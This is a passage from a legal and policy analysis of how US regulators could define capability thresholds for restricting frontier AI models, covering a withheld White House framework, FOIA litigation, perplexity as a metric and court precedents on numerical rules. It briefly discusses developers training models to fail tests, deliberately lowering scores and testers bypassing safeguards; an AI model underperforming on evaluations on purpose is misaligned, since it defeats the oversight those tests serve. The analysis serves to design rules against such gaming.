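Another weakness of a test-based definition is timing. A developer can predict its compute before training, but it learns its test score only after spending most of the money. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), companies wanted to know early whether models in development were likely to qualify. Officials later encouraged them to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the test more accurate but means companies wait longer for the result.

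Officials have good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worried American officials most. But a developer that knows neither the questions nor the passing score cannot check its own model. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials.

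### The unpublished framework

The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives the model, and help choose those partners. The White House said it had finished the framework on 1 August but declined to publish it.

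Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It also reports that the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. Only a few employees would have access to the model during the review, and the developer would keep detailed logs of who used it.

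"State of the art" is a relative test, so a model might leave the class because a competitor released a better one. The test keeps the class small but has little to do with danger, because a model that can break into a hospital's network does not become safer when a stronger one appears. A developer also cannot know whether its model is state of the art without knowing what its rivals are about to release.

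The framework excludes open models, and its text says that it cannot be read to restrict them after release. A developer cannot recall published weights, so a restriction after release would achieve little. But the inability to recall weights is also the strongest reason to test an open model before release, and the exclusion seems to forgo that testing. Officials may have had doubts about the exclusion. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

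Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended the meeting where officials previewed the framework. Companies that were not invited still did not know what it contained. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. According to Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

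Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. According to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Arthur Rothrock, whose company had challenged the June order, submitted a declaration in support. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group argued that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify". It also sought the participants' names, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the classified thresholds, so even a complete victory would not reveal how capable a model has to be to meet them.

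On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of what it withheld, which ran to 60 pages:

- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, identifying partners cleared for early access.

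The government has a reasonable case for withholding the messages, since it says the names came from developers' confidential customer lists. Its case for withholding the framework is less clear. It claimed the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information, and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage". But according to Axios, a White House official treated the framework as unclassified in August, while saying that the government still did not have to share it widely. The government may have classified the document since then, or the official may have been wrong. The government also claimed other exemptions, including one for internal deliberations, so its case does not depend on classification alone. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by early November.

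### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced a limited preview "at their request" in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, adding that this should not become the long-term default.

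The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release a model.

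The request kept GPT-5.6 from most customers for 13 days, compared with 18 days for the June order on Fable 5. But unlike Legion, which sued over the Fable 5 order, OpenAI's customers had no order to challenge. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the release "without any public order". A customer would first have had to show that the request was really a command, which would have been difficult while the White House was publicly denying it, although OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

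The request benefited both sides. OpenAI kept control of its launch and faced no penalties, and officials had time to test the model before the public could use it. But nobody outside the discussions can tell whether GPT-5.6 met some general standard or the parties reached a deal.

### A public holding category for exports

Mayer Brown has suggested that once the Commerce Department knows which technical features concern it, it could publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that warrant export controls but have no permanent entry on the control list. This method would be more open because all developers could read the same criteria.

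The Bureau of Industry and Security already used the category for AI in January 2020, when it covered software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in geospatial images. The Bureau listed what the software had to do, such as letting a user mark examples of an object and then training a network to find more of them, so any company's product could meet the description.

A 0Y521 entry lasts for one year unless the Bureau extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. That suits AI, where a dangerous ability may become common within a year. The Bureau would still have to find parameters it could publish. If it used the NSA's classified score, the entry would lose its main advantage over a private letter. The entry would also determine only which models the Department controls, not whether a foreign customer's remote use of one counts as an export.

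### Bans based on "precursor" traits

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would make existing systems illegal. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress.

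A ban on models with certain traits directly addresses what legislators fear, and a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. But many traits come in degrees. For example, AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers, including code they use to train new models, while people direct the work. A ban on self-improvement would have to state how much of that work people must do. Otherwise, officials would decide case by case, restoring much of the uncertainty that a general rule is supposed to remove.

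### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric, which measures how well a model predicts text.

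To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power L. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options.

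Unlike compute, perplexity measures a result, so it reflects improvements in training methods. This matters more as progress speeds up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's own perplexity record, measured on its internal code. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. A compute threshold would miss whatever part of that gain came from better methods.

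Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning.

His point about missing abilities is especially important for cybersecurity. OpenAI's figures describe base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that teaches them to carry out long tasks. Two products built on the same base model would have the same score even if only one had learned to write working exploits. If regulators limited only perplexity, a developer could stop improving the base model and spend its money on the later training instead. California's compute count is harder to avoid this way because it includes reinforcement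 learning.

Developers can game any public test, but perplexity is unusually easy to game. A developer can lower a model's perplexity by training it on text similar to the test text, without making it more capable in general. Using a secret text would help, but someone would have to choose it, and a model might predict one company's code well because its developer writes code in the same style. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so testers would have to convert the scores to a common unit, such as loss per character.

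Perplexity might still work as an early warning that a model needs closer testing, which is how Arnold and Bernardo use compute. It would have been a poor basis for the June order, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have had the same score, and the score would not have shown whether either could break into a computer.

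## What a capability threshold needs to survive review

A capability threshold covers every model that reaches a set score on a test, whoever made it. It avoids the most obvious objection to the orders against Claude, that they target a single model, but officials then have to justify their choice of test and score. EFF, which opposed the June order, accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation, as long as the rules are "rational and evenhanded". Courts have applied a similar standard for decades to numerical rules about telephones, cable television and pesticides.

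No court appears to have reviewed a capability threshold for AI yet, but the existing law suggests eight requirements.

| Requirement | Main legal source | Could a court enforce it against an export control? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A statute that permits a rule for a class | The statute, as judges read it under *Loper Bright* | Only if the rule breaks a clear command |
| A measure tied to the harm | APA, under *State Farm* | No |
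| Test results for the models covered and the models spared | APA, including the like-cases rule | No |
| Reasons for the number | APA | No |
| A published standard | Due process and section 552 of the APA | Yes |
| Notice and comment, or a valid exception | Section 553 of the APA | No |
| A way out | The statute, and sometimes the First Amendment | Sometimes |
| Periodic revision | The statute, and the APA if the facts have changed | Only if the statute clearly requires it |

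The last column follows from section 4821, which exempts export controls from most of the APA. If access to a model counts as speech, a judge could examine the threshold's measure and number under the First Amendment, even in an export case. A threshold for releasing models inside the United States would need a different statute and would normally have to meet all eight requirements.

### Power to regulate a class

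Under *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute allows. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. The judge then checks that the agency stayed within its power and explained its choice. If Congress told an agency to license models capable of serious cyberattacks, the agency could choose the test and the score at which a model needs a license, but it could not require licenses for models that worried it for some other reason.

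The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lost a case of this kind in *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001). Congress had told the FCC to limit the size of cable companies so that no company, or group acting jointly, could unfairly keep a channel from reaching viewers. The FCC capped each company at 30% of subscribers, so that a channel could survive even if the two largest companies turned it down. The D.C. Circuit saw nothing unfair in two companies independently making the same choice, and the FCC had no evidence that they colluded. On that record, the statute supported a cap of 60% at most. The FCC lost even though the judges applied the doctrine of deference that *Loper Bright* later ended.

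The export statute lets the Commerce Department control types of technology, so a class rule is a more natural use of it than a letter to one company. But a class rule would still face the problem that using a model remotely may not be an export. The Department avoided a similar problem with chips in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. If the data centre starts doing so later, its owner needs a licence too. The Department can attach this control to the chips because they were physically exported, whereas Fable 5 stays on servers that Anthropic controls. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

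No federal statute requires a licence to release a model to Americans. An agency that claimed the power to require one under an older law would face *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic and political importance. Rozenshtein concluded in June that Congress would have to create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process". He pointed out that Dario Amodei had asked for something similar days before the order against Fable 5. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism.

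### Choosing what to measure

The agency has to connect its test to the harm that Congress wanted to prevent. If the harm is cyberattacks, a test of whether a model can break into a realistic network is a good fit, and a general mathematics exam is a poor one. Once the agency has shown that connection, judges rarely choose between competing tests.

In *Hercules Incorporated v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978), a manufacturer challenged a limit on discharges of the pesticide toxaphene. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tested toxaphene on six marine species and based the limit on the most sensitive one, the pinfish. Hercules preferred a field study of an estuary. It also argued that stress had lowered the laboratory fish's resistance. The D.C. Circuit called the choice between the laboratory tests and the field study "a quintessential policy judgment" for the agency. Tests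 on the other species supported the pinfish results, and Congress had asked for an "ample margin of safety".

An agency could defend testing models without their safeguards in much the same way. Such a test shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, so it suits a statute about jailbreaks or stolen weights. If Congress was concerned about what ordinary customers can do, it makes more sense to test the product those customers receive and give testers a fixed amount of time to get past its safeguards. Either way, the agency could not fairly compare Fable 5 without safeguards to GPT-5.5 with them.

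It may be best to use raw ability to decide which models the rule covers, and the strength of the safeguards to decide what their developers must do. The rule would then cover both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Fable 5 would face lighter requirements. On 26 June the Commerce Department did roughly the opposite.

The record should contain test results for both the models the rule covers and the models it exempts. Otherwise, nobody can check that the threshold separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The D.C. Circuit ruled in the DJI case that an agency need not search for every similar company, but that ruling is less useful to an agency that claims to have classified a whole field of models.

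An agency also needs to test every model under the same conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". An agency that used different setups for two developers could find a 30-point gap between equally capable models.

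### How exact the number must be

Arnold and Bernardo compare thresholds to speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a little arbitrary, because nothing special happens at 66, but governments set speed limits anyway. Judges also largely accept that a legal limit can be a little arbitrary.

The FCC limited what local telephone companies could charge long-distance companies for connecting calls. In 1999 it decided to relax these limits in any city where competitors had installed enough equipment in the local company's exchange buildings. For some services, the local company got partial freedom over its prices when competitors were in 15% of the buildings and more freedom at 50%. The long-distance companies objected that installed equipment is a poor measure of competition and that the FCC had chosen its percentages arbitrarily.

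In the D.C. Circuit's *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), Judge Sentelle wrote that the FCC could use an imperfect measure of competition because it was reasonable and easy to verify. An agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air" and must explain how its threshold relates to the problem, but it does not have to find the best threshold "with pinpoint precision". The FCC had checked its percentages against real markets and found that equipment in about 18% of buildings coincided with more than 2,000 miles of competitors' fibre. It had also required more evidence of competition before granting more freedom.

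The D.C. Circuit applied the same test to a gun rule in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Jones* (2013). The federal firearms bureau had ordered dealers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas to report anyone who, within five business days, bought two or more of certain semi-automatic rifles. A trade group said the bureau should have targeted individual dealers whose rifles were repeatedly found in Mexico. The court upheld the order because those four states were the main sources of the guns that Mexican authorities recovered and American officials traced.

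The court also held that an agency only has to consider alternatives that are obvious, or that are both significant and viable. The trade group had not suggested its alternative when the bureau asked for comments, which made it hard to argue later that the alternative was obvious. An AI developer that prefers a different test or a higher threshold should therefore say so during the comment period.

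Courts do not extend this deference to an agency that gives no reason for its number. In *Time Warner*, the FCC had also barred cable companies from filling more than 40% of their channels with programmes from their own affiliates. The judges expected it to explain why 50% was too high and 30% too low, though not to prove that 40% was better than 39% or 41%. The FCC had said only that 40% seemed an appropriate balance. The court applied First Amendment scrutiny because the rule limited what cable companies could show, but it suggested that the explanation would have failed ordinary review too.

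Courts also stop deferring to an agency when its reasons are out of date. After losing in court in 2001, the FCC recalculated its cap on the share of subscribers that one company could serve. It estimated that a new channel needed to reach 19.03 million of the country's 96 million subscribers, and that a typical channel reached only 27.42% of the subscribers of the companies that carried it. A new channel therefore needed companies serving (19.03 ÷ 96) ÷ 0.2742, or roughly 70%, of all subscribers to be open to it. That left 30% as the most that any one company could serve, the same cap the FCC had used since 1993.

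In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the D.C. Circuit struck down the cap. The 19.03 million figure relied on data from 1984 to 2001. Satellite companies had since grown to serve about a third of all subscribers, so a channel that a cable company rejected had other ways to reach viewers. The FCC said satellite competition was difficult to assess. Judge Ginsburg wrote that difficulty may justify simplifying a calculation, but not ignoring such an important factor, especially after the court had told the agency to consider it.

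An agency that restricts AI models could easily set a threshold at a round number because it sounds serious, or keep a threshold after rivals have made it pointless.

### A published standard

The government may penalise a company only if the company could have found out what the law required. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled General Electric's fine because the company could not have worked out that reading in advance. This requirement of fair notice is especially important in export law, where the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules.

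Under Section 552 of the APA, an agency also may not harm anyone by applying a rule it should have published but did not, unless that person had actual notice of its terms. This section still applies under the export statute. But it exempts properly classified matters, so a classified threshold would mainly raise a due process question. Officials could partly address that question by telling the developer's cleared staff the passing score before any duty applied. That would help Anthropic or OpenAI more than a start-up unknown to officials.

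The government can usually keep test questions secret while publishing the standard. Medical boards, for example, publish what an exam covers and the passing mark but not the questions. An AI agency could publish a description of the tasks, the tools and time the model gets, the passing score and a few old questions. A phrase such as "advanced cyber capabilities" would be a much weaker standard on its own, because developers could reasonably disagree about which models meet it.

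Secrecy also creates a problem when the agency asks for comments. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must disclose the technical studies it relies on, including the parts that weaken its case. Those studies were not classified, and courts might allow more secrecy for a test involving cyberweapons. But a developer that sees only its model's score cannot usefully dispute the test.

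### Comments and emergency exceptions

Before adopting a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment and answer the important objections. The final rule then usually takes effect at least 30 days after the agency publishes it. The whole process often takes a year or more, longer than most AI models stay at the frontier.

The APA allows an agency to skip these steps for "good cause" if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but the agency must state its reasons in the rule. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted the danger of another attack like those of September 11 as good cause for aviation officials to adopt rules without advance comments. The rules provided for revoking the licences of pilots whom the government considered security threats.

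In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected an emergency rule that let engine makers pay a penalty instead of meeting an emissions limit. The rule was meant to help one company, Navistar, which was running out of emissions credits, and the judges did not consider its business troubles an emergency. An agency that restricts AI models would have a stronger case if it could show that people were about to use them in serious attacks. Its case would be weaker if it had known about the danger for months, or if the risk came from abilities that were already widely available.

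A separate exception covers military and foreign affairs functions. Courts have read it narrowly, because almost any rule about foreigners or trade affects other countries in some way. Some courts have asked whether public comments would cause clearly undesirable international consequences. The exception might cover a rule that names the foreign governments likely to misuse a model, but it probably would not cover a safety threshold for releasing models to Americans.

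The Commerce Department needs neither exception to issue an export control, but it often takes comments after a rule has taken effect. The November chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public had 60 days to comment. Data centres already supplying the restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule also took effect at once, but companies had four months to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

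Taking comments after a rule takes effect is a reasonable compromise if the agency uses them. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules that followed interim rules issued before public comment, and declined to consider whether officials had kept an open mind in between. An agency could adopt a temporary threshold in an emergency, collect comments while it was in force, and then replace it with a final rule that would be harder to challenge on procedural grounds.

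### A way out and a date for review

Exemptions make a strict threshold easier to defend, though no general principle requires every rule to offer them. In *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), the D.C. Circuit linked an agency's freedom to use general rules to its willingness to consider waivers in special cases. TikTok's ability to avoid the ban through a sale also helped the government defend the law. If a court treated a licence requirement for a model as a restraint on speech, the requirement would need to give the developer clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and access to a judge.

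The most useful way for a developer to get relief from a capability threshold is to improve its safeguards. It could qualify for lighter restrictions by showing that independent testers, given a set time, could not get the product to display the dangerous capabilities. It could also request a new test if it thought the first was wrong, or permission to serve particular customers, such as hospitals. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has been in use for months without contributing materially to the risk, and note that the developer, an outside body or the regulator could certify that it qualifies.

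AI benchmark scores go out of date far faster than the cable data in *Comcast*. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported that frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka". ARC-AGI-3 does not measure hacking, but it shows how quickly scores can rise. A regulatory threshold of 50% set in March would have covered no models at first and models from at least two developers by November.

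An agency should not raise a capability threshold merely because many models now meet it. If a score of 50 means that a model can disable a power station, ten such models are more worrying than one. But restricting each of them may do less good, because an attacker who cannot use one will use another. When the agency reviews the rule, it should therefore ask separately whether the score still indicates the danger and whether the restriction still prevents it. Because models are improving so quickly, a review every six months would be reasonable. A rule that expired after a year unless the agency renewed it would give officials a reason to do the review.

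### Classes with one member

A threshold is not unlawful just because it covers only one model on the day it takes effect. Hercules said that it was the only manufacturer the toxaphene rule affected. The D.C. Circuit replied that the EPA had to answer the same questions whether the pollution came from "one manufacturer or one thousand". The Tenth Circuit quoted that line in a 1989 case involving a mining company, according to the case-citation site Syfert.

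A dispute over a Montana smelter raised the question more directly. Quimbee's *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus* explains that the EPA proposed limits on sulphur oxides in Deer Lodge County, where the Anaconda Company was the only significant source. Anaconda demanded a hearing like a trial, and a district judge agreed because the limits applied to nobody else and depended only on facts about the company, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The Tenth Circuit reversed, partly because Anaconda had sued too early, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Anaconda Company v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The court also wrote that the limits' effect on only one company was not decisive, since other people had an interest in the county's air.

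Whether an agency can use a general rule or must let a company respond depends more on the kind of question it has to answer than on the number of companies affected. A rule is suitable for a general question, such as how much damage a model with a score of 70 could do. Whether Anthropic refused to fix a flaw on 12 June is a question about one company's conduct, so Anthropic should get to see the evidence and answer it. The agency cannot avoid that duty by replacing the company's name with "any developer that refused a request to withdraw its model on 12 June".

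A threshold that officials set with one model in mind is harder to judge. Regulators often act because a particular product alarmed them, which is fine if their rule fits the danger. The pretext cases become relevant when regulators choose the target first and look for a number afterwards. The order of events is good evidence of whether they did. Few people will believe that an agency picked its threshold to catch one developer if it published the threshold before running the tests. An agency that saw the scores first needs an explanation that would make sense to someone who had not seen them.

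### A hypothetical with four models

Suppose that an agency, acting under a valid statute about cyberattacks, tests four American models under identical conditions. Model A scores 71, B 68, C 59 and D 44, each with a 95% margin of error of 4 points either way. Assume that this margin reflects the limited number of tasks in the test and that the errors are independent.

| Model | Score | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
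| A | 71 | 67–75 |
| B | 68 | 64–72 |
| C | 59 | 55–63 |
| D | 44 | 40–48 |

To compare two models, the agency has to combine their errors. The error in the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A leads B by only 3 points, so the test does not reliably separate them. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the models, there is about a 15% chance that B is better at hacking than A. The test does reliably separate B from C, which scores 9 points lower, and C from D, which scores 15 points lower still.

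If the agency issued an order naming A, the scores would support treating A differently from C and D, but not from B. The agency has B's score in its files, so it cannot say that it never considered B. Having the highest score would be a weak reason by itself for singling out A, so the agency needs another reason that is relevant to cyberattacks. For example, anyone might be able to use A while only 50 vetted companies can use B, or testers might have bypassed A's safeguards in an hour but failed to bypass B's after a month. A plan to act on B next could also justify starting with A, as in *Personal Watercraft*, if the agency explained why A was more urgent.

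A threshold of 60 would cover A and B but not C and D. Its main advantage is that it treats the two similar models alike. The agency still has to explain what a score of 60 means, perhaps by showing that models above 60 can usually take over a company network without human help, while models below it usually get stuck. It also has to deal with C, which is one point below the threshold and has about a 31% chance of truly belonging above it. The court in *Time Warner* would not require proof that 60 is better than 59, but the agency should explain how it handles close results.

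Although written as a general rule, a threshold of 70 covers only A today, so it currently has the same effect as the order naming A. Unlike that order, it could cover a later version of B, and it tells A's developer which ability brought its model in. Based on the test, however, A has only about a 69% chance of truly being above 70, and B has about a 16% chance. To defend the threshold, the agency would need evidence of an important change near 70, such as models gaining the ability to attack several networks at once. Ideally, it would also have a record showing that it chose 70 before seeing the scores.

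The treatment of the error can matter as much as the number.

| Threshold | Covered by the score alone | Covered only if the whole range is at or above the line | Covered if any part of the range reaches the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | A and B | A and B | A, B and C |
| 70 | A | None | A and B |

An agency that must provide a margin of safety, as the EPA had to in *Hercules*, could defend the last column. An agency that imposes heavy penalties has better reason to use the middle column. At a threshold of 60, the rule covers A and B under every approach, so the choice affects only C. At 70, the rule could cover zero, one or two models, which makes it much harder to claim that the test singled out A.

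A threshold of 64 would fall between the ranges for B and C, so every approach would give the same result. But that gap exists only because of the four models now on the market, and the next one might score 62. The agency would still need to explain why a model that scores 64 is dangerous. It could instead test the models on more tasks. Halving the error to 2 points would take about four times as many tasks. If the scores stayed the same, A's lead of 3 points would then just exceed the error in the difference, which would be 2.8 points.

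### Updates and models beyond the government's reach

Suppose B's developer releases an update a week after the test. The agency cannot retest every small change, but the developer could easily escape a rule that applied only to the exact version tested. A workable rule would let a new version keep the old version's status until a retest, and would require a retest after training aimed at cyber skills or after a large general improvement. Arnold and Bernardo think regulators can often combine the paperwork for similar models, but that rules against particular dangers may need to cover models derived or distilled from a restricted one. If an update scores only a point or two higher, the difference is too close to the test's error to show much.

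Now suppose that a foreign model, E, scores 70 and anyone can download its weights. As with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, leaving E out does not violate the like-cases rule if the agency has no power over it, but it makes the restriction on A less useful. The agency could answer that E is harder to run, that many attackers prefer a hosted service, or that slowing some attackers is worthwhile. In the gun case, the reporting order survived even though the trade group had pointed out that traffickers could buy rifles in other states. Under First Amendment scrutiny, the agency would need better evidence that restricting A achieves something.

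The AI Diffusion Rule automatically exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, and a capability rule could do the same. But one powerful open model would then exempt every weaker closed model, even any that were dangerous, so the agency might prefer to review the threshold rather than let it change automatically.

An American open model is a harder case because the agency has power over it, at least before release. Arnold and Bernardo would generally exempt open models but allow restrictions if the government shows that the models materially increase a particular risk and that milder measures would not be enough. If the agency covers closed models and exempts equally capable American open ones, it will need to explain why it is more lenient with the models it cannot recall. The benefits of open research may be a good reason for the exemption, but only if the statute lets the agency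 consider them.

### The case against thresholds

The most serious objection to a threshold is that it takes too long to set and apply. If officials learn that people can use a public model to attack hospitals, they cannot spend months choosing test questions. Even running an existing test on every rival model might take weeks, and an order against the model they know about could prevent harm in the meantime.

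Developers can also game a threshold by training a model to fail the test, or by selling a model that scores below the threshold together with separate software that makes it much better at hacking. Officials may also treat a precise score as a measurement of danger when it only measures performance on a set of tasks. They might then leave a model below the threshold alone even though a security agency had good evidence that criminals were using it.

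The risk that developers will game a capability threshold is a reason to write it carefully. In *Hercules*, the EPA limited the total amount of toxaphene as well as its concentration, so that a factory could not comply by adding clean water. An AI agency could test models with the best tools available to customers, change the test questions regularly, and treat software sold with a model as part of it. It could also penalise developers that deliberately lowered their models' scores. These measures would not prevent all gaming, but an order that names a model is also easy to evade. The firearms bureau argued in the gun case that if it targeted individual dealers, buyers would go to others and it would have to keep changing its list. Officials who restrict models by name would have the same problem each time a rival model caught up.

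A capability score can look more precise than it is, but that is mostly a reason not to rely on the score alone. Officials can publish the score's margin of error, retest close cases, and keep the power to cover a model that scores below the threshold when they have specific evidence against it. They should have to explain each use of that power, or the exception would bring back the problems of model-specific restrictions.

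Delay is a harder objection to answer, and a threshold probably cannot completely replace emergency powers. A short order against one model, followed by a class rule, would address most of the problem. In the hypothetical, officials with new evidence of a dangerous jailbreak in A could restrict it for 30 days. They would state the evidence, limit the order to the users and abilities that created the danger, and show A's developer enough to fix the flaw. They would commit to testing B, C and D within two weeks. If B had the same problem, they would restrict both or lift the order on A. A temporary threshold could then take over while the public commented on a permanent one.

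Existing law partly supports this sequence. Section 4817 allows interim controls on technology that the government has already identified, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letters do not prevent the Commerce Department from adopting more tailored controls later. But the June order had no end date and did not commit the Department to testing other models, and the November rule that followed was about chips.

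Officials may find an interim order more convenient than the rule that should replace it. They could renew the order every 30 days and, as in June, obtain commitments from the developer before any judge ruled. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing only one renewal unless the agency had proposed a class rule and published the rivals' results.
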